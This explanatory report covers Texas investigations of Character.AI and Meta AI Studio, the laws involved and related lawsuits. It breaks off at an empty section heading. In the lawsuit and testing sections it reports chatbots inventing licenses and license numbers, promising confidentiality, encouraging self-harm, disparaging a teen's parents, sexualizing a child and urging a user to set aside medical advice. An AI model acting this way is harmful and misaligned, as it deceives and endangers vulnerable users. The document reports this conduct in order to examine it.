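# Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's investigations of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, 2024–2025

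## The Texas laws behind the investigations

In December 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation of Character.AI and 14 other companies over children's privacy and safety. In August 2025, he began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta AI Studio had deceptively presented chatbots as mental-health tools. Opening an investigation is not a finding that a company broke the law, and little of the record of either investigation is public.

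Character Technologies, Inc. runs Character.AI, a chatbot service on which users talk with AI characters, many made by other users. Meta AI Studio is Meta's tool for making custom AI chatbots and sharing them on its apps, which include Facebook and Instagram. On both services, users rather than company employees often name and describe the chatbots.

The attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, and his office's consumer protection division sues businesses in the state's name. The office cannot fine a company itself. It has to go to court, which decides any penalty. Three statutes are relevant to the investigations, one on minors' use of online services, one on personal data and one on misleading business conduct.

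### The SCOPE Act

The Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act (SCOPE Act) took effect on September 1, 2024, three months before the first investigation. Under its text, the Texas Legislature's *Use of Digital Services by Minors*, almost all of the Act applies only to a service that meets three conditions together:

1. It connects users so that they can interact socially with other users.
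2. It lets a user create a public or semi-public profile for signing in and using the service.
3. It lets a user create or post content that other users can view, for instance on a message board, in a chat room or in a main feed.

The law exempts small businesses and services that offer only email or direct messaging. It also exempts services that mainly provide news, sports, commerce or content "primarily generated or selected by the digital service provider", as long as any chat function is incidental. The conditions fit a chatbot less clearly than they fit a social network.

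The Act's duties concern "known minors", people whom the company knows to be under 18. A company must ask for a user's age before opening an account, and a user who registers as under 18 remains a known minor until they turn 18. A user also becomes a known minor if a parent notifies the company that the user is under 18 or successfully disputes the registered age. The Act does not require most services to obtain proof of age, so a 14-year-old who registers as 20 will usually get no protection until a parent intervenes.

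For a known minor, the company may collect only the personal information it reasonably needs to provide the service, and may use that information only for the purpose it was collected for. It may not share, disclose or sell the information, collect the minor's precise location, show the minor targeted advertising or allow purchases. A parent can change any of these defaults once the company has verified the parent's identity and relationship to the child. The company must also give verified parents tools to control the child's privacy and account settings, restrict any purchases they have allowed, and monitor and limit the child's time on the service. Verified parents may ask to see, download or delete the child's data.

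A company's most demanding duty is to have a strategy for keeping known minors away from sexual material that Texas law treats as harmful to them, and from content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, substance abuse, bullying, grooming and several related harms. The strategy must include a list of material to block, filters to enforce the list, a database of misspellings people use to evade the filters, and human checks on whether the filters work. It must also make the company's algorithm code available to independent security researchers, though the Act does not require anyone to disclose a trade secret.

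A violation of the SCOPE Act counts as a deceptive trade practice, and only the attorney general's consumer protection division can bring a case on that basis. Parents of an affected child may sue for an injunction or a declaration of their rights, but they cannot sue for money under the Act or bring a class action.

### The court challenges to the SCOPE Act

Opponents challenged the filtering duty in court before it took effect. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice, trade groups whose members include Meta, Google and X, sued Paxton on July 30, 2024. A student group, Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, sued on August 16, along with a 16-year-old, an advertising agency and a man who posts about living with bipolar disorder. Both sets of plaintiffs asked a federal district court in Texas for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the state from enforcing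 a law while the case is pending.

On August 30, 2024, the district court blocked the filtering duty and let the rest of the Act take effect. Circuit Judge Dana Douglas (2026) recounts the court's three reasons in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*. The duty failed strict scrutiny, the most severe First Amendment test, because it restricted too much speech and also left gaps. Its wording was unconstitutionally vague. The duty also conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else has posted.

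On February 7, 2025, the same court again blocked the filtering duty, this time in the students' case. It also blocked the ban on targeted advertising, the duty to keep advertisers from aiming unlawful products at minors, and the age checks required of sites where more than a third of the material is obscene or harmful to minors. The judge found that all four provisions failed strict scrutiny. He left age registration in force because the plaintiffs had not shown that it prohibited speech by itself.

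Texas appealed both orders to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, where a three-judge panel issued a divided ruling on July 24, 2026. Writing for the majority, Douglas upheld the block on the filtering requirement under Section 230 alone and did not rule on the First Amendment. The state had argued that the Act punishes a company for lacking a strategy, whether or not any post harms a child, and so does not hold it liable for other people's speech. The majority looked at what compliance would require and found that a company could comply only by monitoring and removing users' posts, which is a publisher's work. If the state's argument succeeded, Douglas reasoned, a state could avoid Section 230 entirely by rewriting any lawsuit it forbids as a statutory duty.

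The majority would have lifted the second injunction. The Act regulates platforms, not the students or the advertising agency, who had not shown that any platform was likely to suppress their posts because of it. Their challenge to the age checks failed because the Supreme Court had upheld a very similar Texas requirement for pornographic websites in 2025.

Judge James Ho, dissenting in part, would have lifted both injunctions. In his view, a platform that selects and arranges users' posts is speaking for itself, and Section 230 protects it only from liability for the speech of others. Texas relied on the same idea in its request for a rehearing, telling the court that the Act regulates the companies' "own speech and expressive products", according to MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026). MediaPost's *Court Should Reject Texas Push To Revive 'Harmful'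 Content Law* (2026) reported that CCIA and NetChoice opposed the request in September.

On October 28, the Fifth Circuit granted Texas the rehearing it had sought before the full court in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026) and vacated the July opinion. The order does not set a date for argument or mention the district court's two injunctions. The most natural reading is that both stand as they did before July, including the one the panel would have lifted. The last column below assumes that reading.

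| SCOPE Act provisions | December 2024 | August 2025 | Since October 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of harmful content | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Targeted-advertising ban, duty on ads for unlawful products, age checks for sexual material | Enforceable | Blocked | Probably blocked |
| Age registration, limits on collecting and sharing data, parental tools | Enforceable | Enforceable | Enforceable |

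The privacy and parental-control provisions, in other words, have been available to Paxton throughout.

### The TDPSA

The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA) is the state's general consumer privacy law, in force since July 1, 2024. It covers most companies, other than small businesses, that handle Texans' personal data. The Texas Legislature's *Consumer Data Protection* classifies personal data collected from a known child as "sensitive data", along with health diagnoses and precise locations. A company needs an adult's consent to process that adult's sensitive data. For a known child's data, it must follow the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which requires verifiable parental consent. A company that meets COPPA's consent rules also meets the Texas consent requirement.

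The TDPSA defines a child as a person under 13, whereas the SCOPE Act protects minors under 18. The TDPSA therefore gives the parents of a 15-year-old no say over the teenager's data, although the company must still limit what it collects and get the teenager's own consent to process information such as a mental health diagnosis. Only the SCOPE Act provides the parental tools and the ban on sharing data, so users aged 13 to 17 lack those protections on a service that falls outside the Act's three conditions.

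The TDPSA's knowledge standard is somewhat stricter. A company "knows" a child's age if it has actual knowledge of it or wilfully disregards it, so ignoring obvious signs is no defense.

Only the attorney general can enforce the TDPSA. At least 30 days before suing, he must send the company written notice of the provisions he believes it has violated. He may not sue if, within that period, the company cures the violation and gives him a written statement with supporting documents. A company that continues the violation after that period, or breaches its written statement, faces a penalty of up to $7,500 per violation.

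### The DTPA and the size of a penalty

The Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) dates from 1973 and has no special rules for children, data or software. It outlaws "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade or commerce. The Texas Legislature's *Deceptive Trade Practices* lists 34 examples, and the state can also sue over conduct not on the list. Several examples are relevant to a chatbot that poses as a professional: claiming that a service has approval, characteristics or benefits it lacks, claiming a status a person does not have, and causing confusion about certification.

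The DTPA's definition of "services" covers those "purchased or leased for use". Many people use chatbots without paying, so a company could argue that free use falls outside the definition. The state could answer that the definition of trade and commerce is broader and includes the distribution of any "thing of value".

The DTPA has no cure period, so a company does not end the case by stopping the alleged conduct after the division contacts it. The division must ordinarily make that contact at least seven days before suing and describe the conduct in general terms. The court can order the company to stop permanently, compensate identifiable people and pay a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. In setting the penalty, the judge or jury weighs the seriousness of the conduct, any earlier violations, the amount needed to deter future ones, the economic effect on the company and whether the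 company knew the conduct was illegal.

Neither the DTPA nor the TDPSA defines how to count violations, and the counting method can affect the total penalty far more than the rate per violation. In a hypothetical case, a company shows one misleading statement to 40,000 Texas users. If a court treats the statement as a single violation, the maximum penalty under the DTPA is $10,000. If it counts one violation per user, the maximum is $400 million, or $300 million at the TDPSA's lower rate of $7,500. A court could impose far less than these maximums.

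A newer law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, after Paxton had opened both investigations. It forbids developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime, among other purposes, and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Companies have 60 days to cure a violation and face penalties of up to $200,000 for each one they cannot cure.

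### How a civil investigative demand works

The attorney general's main tool before a lawsuit is the civil investigative demand (CID), a legal order to hand over documents, data or testimony. Under the DTPA, the consumer protection division can issue a CID without a judge's approval, and it need only believe that someone may have documents relevant to the investigation of a possible violation. To issue one under the TDPSA, the attorney general needs "reasonable cause to believe" that a violation has occurred or is occurring.

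A DTPA demand must name the statute and section that may have been violated, describe the general subject and the classes of documents wanted, set a return date and identify who will inspect the material. It can cover any material that a party could obtain through discovery in a Texas civil suit. The division can also require a written report under oath and question people under oath. Under the TDPSA, the attorney general can also demand a company's data protection assessments, which are the internal risk reviews the law requires for sensitive data and targeted advertising.

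A company that objects to the demand can ask a state district court to narrow it, extend the deadline or set it aside. The company must do so before the return date or within 20 days of receiving the demand, whichever comes sooner, and show good cause. Otherwise it must comply. If it refuses, the division can seek a court order. Anyone who hides, destroys or falsifies documents to evade a demand commits a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $5,000.

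Meta and Character Technologies are based outside Texas. The DTPA allows personal service of a demand outside the state if the recipient "has engaged in conduct in violation" of the statute, but an investigation is meant to establish whether the recipient has done so.

Texas law keeps the documents a company hands over confidential by default. The attorney general's office may not show them to outsiders unless the company consents or a court orders it for good cause. The office may use them in enforcement, including in court, but needs the judge's approval before presenting trade secrets. An attorney general may still announce that he has sent a demand, so the public may learn of an investigation from a press release without seeing any of the evidence.

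If the division finds the evidence persuasive, it can sue after contacting the company seven days ahead under the DTPA or giving it 30 days' notice under the TDPSA. It can also settle through the DTPA's "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise that the division files with a court for approval. The company admits nothing by signing, but a later breach counts as initial evidence of a violation, and the division may reopen the matter at any time. An inquiry can also continue indefinitely or end without public notice, because the CID rules set no deadline and do not require the division to announce that it has stopped.

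## December 2024: the children's privacy investigation of Character.AI and 14 other companies

On December 12, 2024, Paxton announced an investigation of 15 companies over their privacy and safety practices for minors. The Texas Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations into Character.AI, Reddit, Instagram, Discord* (2024), names only the four services in its title.

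Paxton cited the SCOPE Act and the TDPSA, both in effect for less than six months. He singled out two duties under the SCOPE Act: companies may not share or sell a minor's personal information without a parent's permission, and they must give parents tools to manage their child's privacy settings. He said the TDPSA sets strict notice and consent rules for minors' data. In the release's only sentence about AI in general, he asserted that the laws' protections "extend to how minors interact with AI products", without giving a legal argument. Some news coverage went further than the release. Smalley wrote in *Texas AG launches investigation into 15 tech companies* that Paxton believed all 15 had violated the two laws, but Paxton had not accused any of them of a specific act.

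At least five more names have since become public. Xu Yuan (2024), in *Pinterest, others probed by Texas over children's data collection*, identified Pinterest, Twitch, WhatsApp and WeChat on December 20. WIRED reported in January that the video site Rumble was also a target, according to *Rumble Among 15 Targets of Texas Attorney General's Child Privacy Probe* (2025), a notice of the article by the law firm Kelley Drye. Meta owns both Instagram and WhatsApp, so the figure of 15 seems to count services rather than their owners. Of these nine services, only Character.AI mainly offers conversation with software, while the others connect people with one another or with what other people post.

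### The lawsuits that came first

Character Technologies was already facing two lawsuits from parents. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), she claimed wrongful death, negligence and violations of Florida's deceptive-practices law. She alleged that Setzer had grown deeply attached to the service's chatbots and that the company did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself.

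Two Texas families sued on December 9, three days before Paxton's announcement. The same lawyers filed their case, *A.F. and A.R. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), in federal court in Marshall, Texas. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed the company's models and rehired both founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

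J.F., a 17-year-old with autism, had downloaded the app in about April 2023, when he was 15. His parents did not allow social media and had set his phone to block apps rated above 12+. Apple's store listed Character.AI as 12+ until July 2024, so he could install it without asking them. Over the following months, they say, he nearly stopped talking, lost 20 pounds, had panic attacks, and hit and bit his mother when she took his phone. She found the app in November 2023.

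The complaint reproduces screenshots of the conversations she found. One character told J.F. that it had hurt itself when it was sad and that "it felt good for a moment." His parents say he had never harmed himself before using the app. When he planned to show them his injuries, a chatbot replied that they did not "sound like the type of people to care." Another, told about limits on his screen time, wrote that it was sometimes "not surprised" to read of a child killing their parents after a decade of abuse. A character described as a psychologist suggested that his parents had stolen his childhood. One character, though, asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and to call a hotline first.

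B.R. was nine when an older child at a youth group showed her the app, and 11 when her mother found out in October 2024. Her mother alleges that Character.AI repeatedly exposed B.R. to "hypersexualized" conversations and caused her to develop sexualized behavior too early. The account of B.R. is much shorter than the one of J.F. and quotes no conversations.

Users can edit a chatbot's replies, but the service labels the edited ones, and the families' lawyers said none of the cited conversations had been altered, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024). The screenshots are therefore good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but weaker evidence that the chatbots caused J.F.'s decline. His parents based that claim largely on timing, since he had thrived in homeschooling until about the summer of 2023, shortly after he began using the app.

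The families argued that Character.AI was a defective product and that its makers had failed to warn parents of the danger. They also alleged negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress and violations of COPPA and the DTPA, and they asked the court to take the service offline until the defendants had fixed it. The allegation closest to Paxton's investigation was that the company had collected children's personal information without parental consent and used it to train the language model behind the chatbots.

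No court decided whether the allegations were true. In April 2025, Judge Roy S. Payne sent the claims to arbitration, giving his reasons orally, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). One child's claims returned to court that October after an arbitrator found the arbitration clause did not cover them, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). On January 6, 2026, the parties jointly asked the court to pause the case because they had reached a settlement, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026).

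The companies agreed to settle the Florida case and others in Colorado and New York at the same time. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the filings did not disclose the terms and that judges still had to approve the agreements. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families, then issued a joint statement crediting the company with "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety.

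Paxton did not mention either lawsuit in the release, although the timing suggests that the Texas suit may have prompted his investigation. He presented the investigations as following his October suit against TikTok under the SCOPE Act. The Center for Humane Technology (2024), a nonprofit that advised on both families' cases, said it was relieved to see state authorities "taking action as well", but did not claim that the suits had prompted that action.

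### How the companies responded

Character.AI told Futurism that it was reviewing the announcement and welcomed "working with regulators". It said it was already launching some of the features Paxton had mentioned, including parental controls. Reuters reported that the companies had no immediate comment that day, and the initial coverage contains no substantive reply from Reddit, Instagram or Discord.

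Character.AI announced safety changes the same day Paxton announced the investigation. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that the company had spent the previous month developing a separate model for teenagers to make "sensitive or suggestive content" less likely. A spokesperson had described the teen model to NPR two days before Paxton's announcement, so the investigation cannot have prompted it. *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024) lists the other changes, including a notice after an hour of use and a referral to a suicide-prevention line when a conversation touched on self-harm.

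Gülen (2024), in *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations*, reported that the parental controls were still in development and that parents could not yet see how their children used the app. Andy Burrows, head of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, called the changes "belated, reactive and completely unsatisfactory", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The teen model could protect only users whom the company recognized as teenagers, and according to the Texas families, the company did nothing to check the ages users gave.

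### Which harms the two laws could reach

The public was alarmed by what chatbots had said to children, but the duties Paxton cited concern data and parental control. The SCOPE Act's filtering duty was closer to the public's concern, but the district court had already blocked it. The judge, Robert Pitman, had remarked that the data provisions "seem to regulate conduct and only incidentally burden speech (if at all)", according to MediaPost's *Texas Investigates Instagram, Reddit, Others Over Children's Privacy*. A privacy case was therefore safer to bring. However, when Paxton later expanded the SCOPE Act investigation of Discord, he went beyond privacy and asserted a "legal obligation" to prevent minors' exposure to extremism and sexual exploitation, which closely resembles the blocked duty.

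The best-documented exchanges in the families' complaint also could not themselves have violated the laws that Paxton cited, because J.F.'s mother found his conversations in November 2023, before either law was in force. B.R.'s use continued into the autumn of 2024, overlapping with the TDPSA for about three months and with the SCOPE Act for about one.

Texas still had a serious argument that the SCOPE Act's limit on reusing data bars a company from training a language model on messages it collected to carry on a conversation with a teenager. People tell companion chatbots things they might otherwise tell a friend or a doctor, and the families alleged that Character Technologies kept those conversations for training. The company could answer that improving the model is part of providing the service. For children under 13, the first question under the TDPSA is whether a parent agreed to the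 processing at all.

The legal argument about parental tools was simpler. By December 12, the SCOPE Act had required them for more than three months, and Character.AI was still building them. If the Act covers the service, that delay alone could be a violation. The tools might also help prevent the harms described in the lawsuits, because a parent who sees a child spending hours with a chatbot can step in. But parents can use the tools only if they know the account exists, and neither J.F.'s parents nor B.R.'s mother did. A company could also comply fully with these provisions and still run a chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice.

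### Whether the SCOPE Act covers Character.AI

In his statement, Paxton assumed that the SCOPE Act applies to AI products. The law firm Hunton did too, describing the Act as covering digital service providers, "including AI companies". But the Act may not apply to Character.AI, because it requires that a service connect users with one another, and most conversations on Character.AI are between one person and software.

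The state's best argument rests on a change legislators made to the bill. An earlier Senate version applied only to a service with "a primary function of connecting users". The Texas Legislature's *House Bill 18 Senate Amendments* shows that a floor amendment removed "a primary function", so a service can meet the condition even if connecting people is a secondary feature. Character.AI had such features. Users could publish their characters for others to talk to, and from October 2023 paying subscribers could hold group chats with other users and several characters at once.

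The company's best defense is the exemption for services that mainly provide their own content, since its language model writes every reply, no matter who named the character. But the exemption also requires that the service's chat function be incidental. Texas could argue that chat is the whole product, while the company could argue that only chat between people counts, and that this is a minor feature of Character.AI.

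The Texas families' complaint supports the company here. They described Character.AI as "not a social media product" and alleged that the company, rather than its users, creates everything the characters write. That description helps their case because Section 230 would not shield the company's own content. It does not bind the state. If Character Technologies claimed the SCOPE Act exemption on the ground that it generates the content, it would weaken any Section 230 defense in suits over what its chatbots said.

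The company might also have claimed to be a small business. The Act uses the federal Small Business Administration's definition, which sets revenue or staff limits for each industry. The families put the company's expected 2024 revenue at only $16.7 million, although Google's payment might have counted toward the limit.

Texas has the stronger argument on the first condition, based on the drafting history. Whether the exemption applies is less clear, and it matters more because an exempt company owes none of the duties Paxton cited.

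### When a company knows that a user is a minor

Even if the Act covers Character.AI, the duties Paxton cited protect only known minors. According to the complaint, B.R. presumably registered as older than she was, so registration would not have made her a known minor. Her mother could have made her one by notifying the company, but did not learn of the account until October 2024.

The families alleged that both children had told the chatbots they were minors. Texas could argue that the company then knew, since it received and stored the messages. The SCOPE Act does not expressly say that a company can learn this only from a registered age or a parent's notice. The company could reply that no one there knows about a sentence in one of millions of automated conversations. It could also point out that the House version of the bill covered a provider that "wilfully disregards" a minor's age,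 and that legislators dropped those words from the Act's definition.

The TDPSA also covers wilful disregard of a child's age, which makes it the stronger law for a child like B.R. A company that stores a child's statement of her age, and has software that can recognize it, would have some difficulty explaining why it did nothing. But the TDPSA's parental consent rule applies only to children under 13, so it would not have helped J.F.

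Many users may have given their real ages. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in November 2026, during the company's bankruptcy, state attorneys general claimed that minors held 2.1 million of its more than 21 million American accounts. If that figure comes from registered ages, the company knew that many of its users were minors, but if it is an estimate based on how people used the service, it is much weaker evidence of what the company knew in December 2024.

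## August 2025: the inquiry into chatbots presented as therapists

On August 18, 2025, eight months after opening the children's privacy investigation, Paxton announced a second one. In the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025), a press release, he said he was investigating chatbot platforms, "including Meta AI Studio and Character.AI," for possible deceptive trade practices and for "misleadingly marketing themselves as mental health tools." He made three main allegations:

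1. The platforms' chatbots impersonate licensed mental health professionals.
2. The chatbots invent qualifications.
3. The chatbots promise confidentiality, although the terms of service show that the companies log conversations and use them for targeted advertising and "algorithmic development."

Paxton had issued civil investigative demands to the companies to find out whether they had broken Texas consumer protection laws. He did not name a statute, but "deceptive trade practices" is the language of the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. He did not publish the demands, so the documents he asked for are unknown. The SCOPE Act investigation of Character.AI was still open.

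He also claimed that chatbots often give users "recycled, generic responses engineered to align with harvested personal data." He offered no evidence for this, and none of the public tests at the time examined it.

Four days earlier, Reuters had reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. That report was not about chatbots posing as therapists, and Paxton did not mention it.

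### Tests of therapist personas

Between April and June 2025, reporters and consumer groups published several tests of therapist personas, which are chatbot characters named or described as therapists, psychologists or similar professionals.

The first, 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, came out on April 29. Over several weeks, a reporter talked to personas on Meta AI Studio, some made by other users and some by the reporter. The reporter told one, "I'm severely depressed," and asked whether it was a licensed therapist. It replied that it was a licensed psychologist. When the reporter asked for its credentials, it listed a doctorate, a board certification, more than ten years of experience and a license number, LP94372. Most of the other personas also made up credentials when pressed.

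Meta changed its safeguards before Texas acted. On June 6, four Democratic senators told the company in a letter that their staff had reproduced many of these results. The reporter retested several of the personas that day and found they now refused to give license numbers, according to 404 Media's *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists*. One said its "provisional license" had expired, another false claim. A persona the reporter had made still gave a license number the following Monday.

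The most detailed tests are in the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint dated June 10. The Federation and 21 other groups addressed it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and to every state's attorney general, so Paxton's office had probably received it two months before his announcement. The Federation tested three chatbots:

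- **"Therapyy" on Meta AI Studio.** A tester asked about its licenses. It claimed to hold them in Washington, D.C., New York and Maryland, and then in 33 other jurisdictions. It also offered a link for checking them, which led to a page that did not exist.
- **"Therapist" on Character.AI.** This persona, with the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist," had more than 46 million interactions. (CBT is cognitive behavioral therapy.) It claimed two professional credentials. When the tester asked for a license number, it replied that its code of ethics did not allow it to give one.
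- **"Trauma therapist" on Character.AI.** The Federation made this persona itself and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. A tester asked where it was licensed, and it named North Carolina and gave the number 5255. The Federation found nobody with that number in the state social work board's directory.

The last test has a weakness, because the tester's question invited the chatbot to agree by including the words "was glad to see you are a licensed therapist." It is also unclear where the test took place. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* put it on Meta's platform, but the Federation discussed it with its Character.AI results.

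The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, ran its tests too late to have influenced Paxton's decision. It published the first on November 14, 2025, according to a later email from the group. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, January 2026) describes conversations with five of Character.AI's most popular therapist and psychiatrist personas. A researcher posing as an adult unhappy with an antidepressant exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each persona. One falsely claimed to be licensed. Two at first urged caution about stopping the drug but later supplied plans for tapering off it, and one of those told the user to "forget the professional advice for a moment."

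These results suggest that the problem on Character.AI continued for at least five months after the announcement. They are not fully independent of the earlier results, because Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America also signed the June complaint.

The tests strongly support Paxton's first two allegations, because chatbots on both services claimed licenses they did not have, often in answer to a simple question. The tests do not measure how often this happened in ordinary use, since the testers chose a few personas and usually asked about credentials directly.

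### Promises of confidentiality

Chatbots on both services also promised privacy. "Therapyy" told the Consumer Federation of America that its conversations were "completely confidential" and complied with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. "Therapist" on Character.AI said it would keep everything confidential unless a subpoena or other legal process required disclosure. When the researcher in the later PIRG test asked the five personas, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?", all of them said they would keep the conversation private, though the psychiatrist made an exception for a risk of harm.

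The companies' policies contradicted these promises. According to the Federation, which consulted them in May 2025, Character.AI's policies let the company use conversations to train its models, create new products and market its services. Meta's policies let it use information from its platforms for advertising and product development, and share that information with third parties. Engadget's *Texas AG to investigate Meta and Character.AI over 'misleading' mental health claims* also reported that both privacy policies disclosed that the companies collected data from conversations with AI.

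However, companies do not always do everything with data that their policies allow. Paxton said companies were exploiting users' interactions for targeted advertising. According to Hengesbach and Winters, Meta began using the content of chatbot conversations to target ads on December 16, 2025, four months after his claim. The claim may have been accurate for Character.AI, or for other data that Meta held, and the CIDs could have settled the question.

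Paxton also raised the possible "concealment of material data usage." Both companies had published their policies, so Texas could not easily argue that they hid these uses entirely, but it could argue that a user who asks a chatbot about privacy and receives a clear promise has little reason to read the policy.

### How the companies responded

Both companies pointed to their disclaimers. A Character.AI spokesperson told Engadget that its user-created characters "are fictional, they are intended for entertainment," and that every chat carried a prominent notice to that effect. Meta said it clearly labeled its AIs and told users that responses came from AI, not people. It also said its AIs were supposed to direct users to qualified medical or safety professionals "when appropriate."

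The two companies' disclaimers differed considerably. According to the Consumer Federation of America, Meta's read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." This notice contained nothing about licenses or therapy, and it scrolled off the screen after the first few messages.

Character.AI displayed a more specific notice at the start of a conversation with a therapist persona: "This is not a real person or licensed professional." This notice also disappeared, and it was in smaller type than the persona's claim to be a licensed therapist. In every chat, Character.AI also told users, in a notice below the text box, to treat what the character said as fiction. Hengesbach and Winters confirmed that this second notice stayed on the screen, so the company's statement about "every chat" was accurate at least by January 2026.

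Critics answered that people, especially children, may pay no attention to disclaimers. Engadget called disclaimers "easy to ignore," and the Federation argued that young users often could not easily see or understand them. This is plausible, especially for a distressed teenager who has been talking to the same character for weeks. But none of the tests measured whether users believed the chatbot or the disclaimer.

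The evidence about children was also weaker than the title of Paxton's release implied. On April 29, a reporter tried to open AI Studio on Instagram from several accounts registered to minors and got only an error page, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*. If Meta kept that block, a claim that it misled children on Instagram would have to rely on earlier conversations or on children who had registered as adults. Texas had an easier case against Character.AI, which let minors hold open-ended conversations until November 2025.

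### Who makes the false statement

The companies' best legal argument is that the personas are their users' creations. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Why is Texas investigating Meta's AI Studio for offering unlicensed therapy?* argued that Meta had only supplied a creative tool, and that holding it liable for what users made might conflict with Section 230. The foundation also doubted that Meta could police therapeutic talk. One AI consultant told it that any workable definition of therapy would include a conversation with a priest, a bartender or a best friend.

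The argument is stronger for some statements than for others. On Character.AI, the creator writes a character's name, tagline, description and greeting. If a user writes "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" as a tagline, the company can reasonably say that the user provided those words. The "Therapist" persona's first list of credentials appeared in its opening message, so its creator may have written that too.

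A chatbot's invented license number usually comes from the company's model rather than the persona's creator. In the clearest example, the Federation's "Trauma therapist," the creator had written that the persona was unlicensed, but the model claimed a license anyway. On AI Studio, Meta's software can also help create the persona. When a writer for eWeek entered only the word "Therapist," the tool produced a picture of a smiling middle-aged woman named "Mindful Maven."

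Meta's change in June also weakens the claim that the company could not control such statements. 404 Media found that after the change, even a persona called "Mafia CEO" gave the same scripted denial when asked whether it was a licensed therapist. The script did not stop every false claim, but it shows that a company can address claims about licenses without deciding which conversations count as therapy.

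On May 21, 2025, three months before Paxton's announcement, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on a motion in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Setzer had talked to a "licensed CBT therapist" persona, among others. The court accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that user-made characters "rely primarily on Character A.I.'s programming and training data." It also declined to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

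Both points would help Texas, but the order decided neither. The court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties later settled before a trial could test them. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs "false hope."

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

A disclaimer helps a company most when it directly contradicts the false claim. Character.AI's opening notice directly contradicted personas' claims to be licensed. A user who read it would have had good reason to doubt a persona's credentials, although the persona might still claim them an hour later, when the notice was gone. Meta's warning that some messages "may be inaccurate" was much weaker because it gave users no particular reason to doubt a license number.

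The Reason Foundation credited Meta with a stronger warning, describing a screenshot of a "psychologist" persona with the words "is not a real person or licensed professional." Those words match Character.AI's notice but not the notice the Federation recorded on Meta's service, so the screenshot may have come from Character.AI.

Neither company's notice dealt properly with confidentiality. Character.AI can say that a fictional therapist's license is part of the fiction, but the user's messages are real and the company stores them. A person who understands that the therapist is software may still believe a promise that the conversation is private. The confidentiality allegation is therefore probably Texas's strongest, even though Paxton overstated what was publicly known about Meta's advertising.

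*AI in Medicine*, an analysis from the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School, leaves open, as a separate question, whether disclaimers can overcome a chatbot's contrary claims. It treats blunt claims to medical credentials as more likely design mistakes that companies have good reason to fix. Meta's partial fix in June 2025 is consistent with that view, but Character.AI's record fits it less well, since one of its most popular personas still had "a licensed therapist" in its description in January 2026.

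### Whether the companies marketed therapy

Paxton accused the platforms of "marketing themselves as mental health tools," but neither company advertised its service that way. According to the Reason Foundation, Meta promoted AI Studio as a way to make characters that tell jokes, generate memes or give travel advice. Meta's terms barred users from soliciting medical advice from its AIs, and Character.AI's terms barred content that "seeks to provide medical, legal, financial or tax advice."

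The companies promoted individual therapist personas. After the Federation's tester stopped using Character.AI, the service sent emails promoting ten different therapist characters over the next 18 days. Meta's service listed AI characters among recommended accounts and placed their messages beside those from friends and family. The companies may have automated this promotion without singling out therapy, but it still brought users back to personas that the companies' own terms appeared to forbid.

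"Marketing" is therefore a poor description of how the companies presented their services as a whole, though it better fits how Character.AI treated its therapist personas. Texas may not need to show marketing, because the DTPA covers deceptive acts in trade or commerce whether or not they are advertisements. The companies could cite their terms of service as proof that they never offered therapy, while Texas could ask why the companies left such popular violations of those terms in place.

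### Pennsylvania's suit over a false medical license

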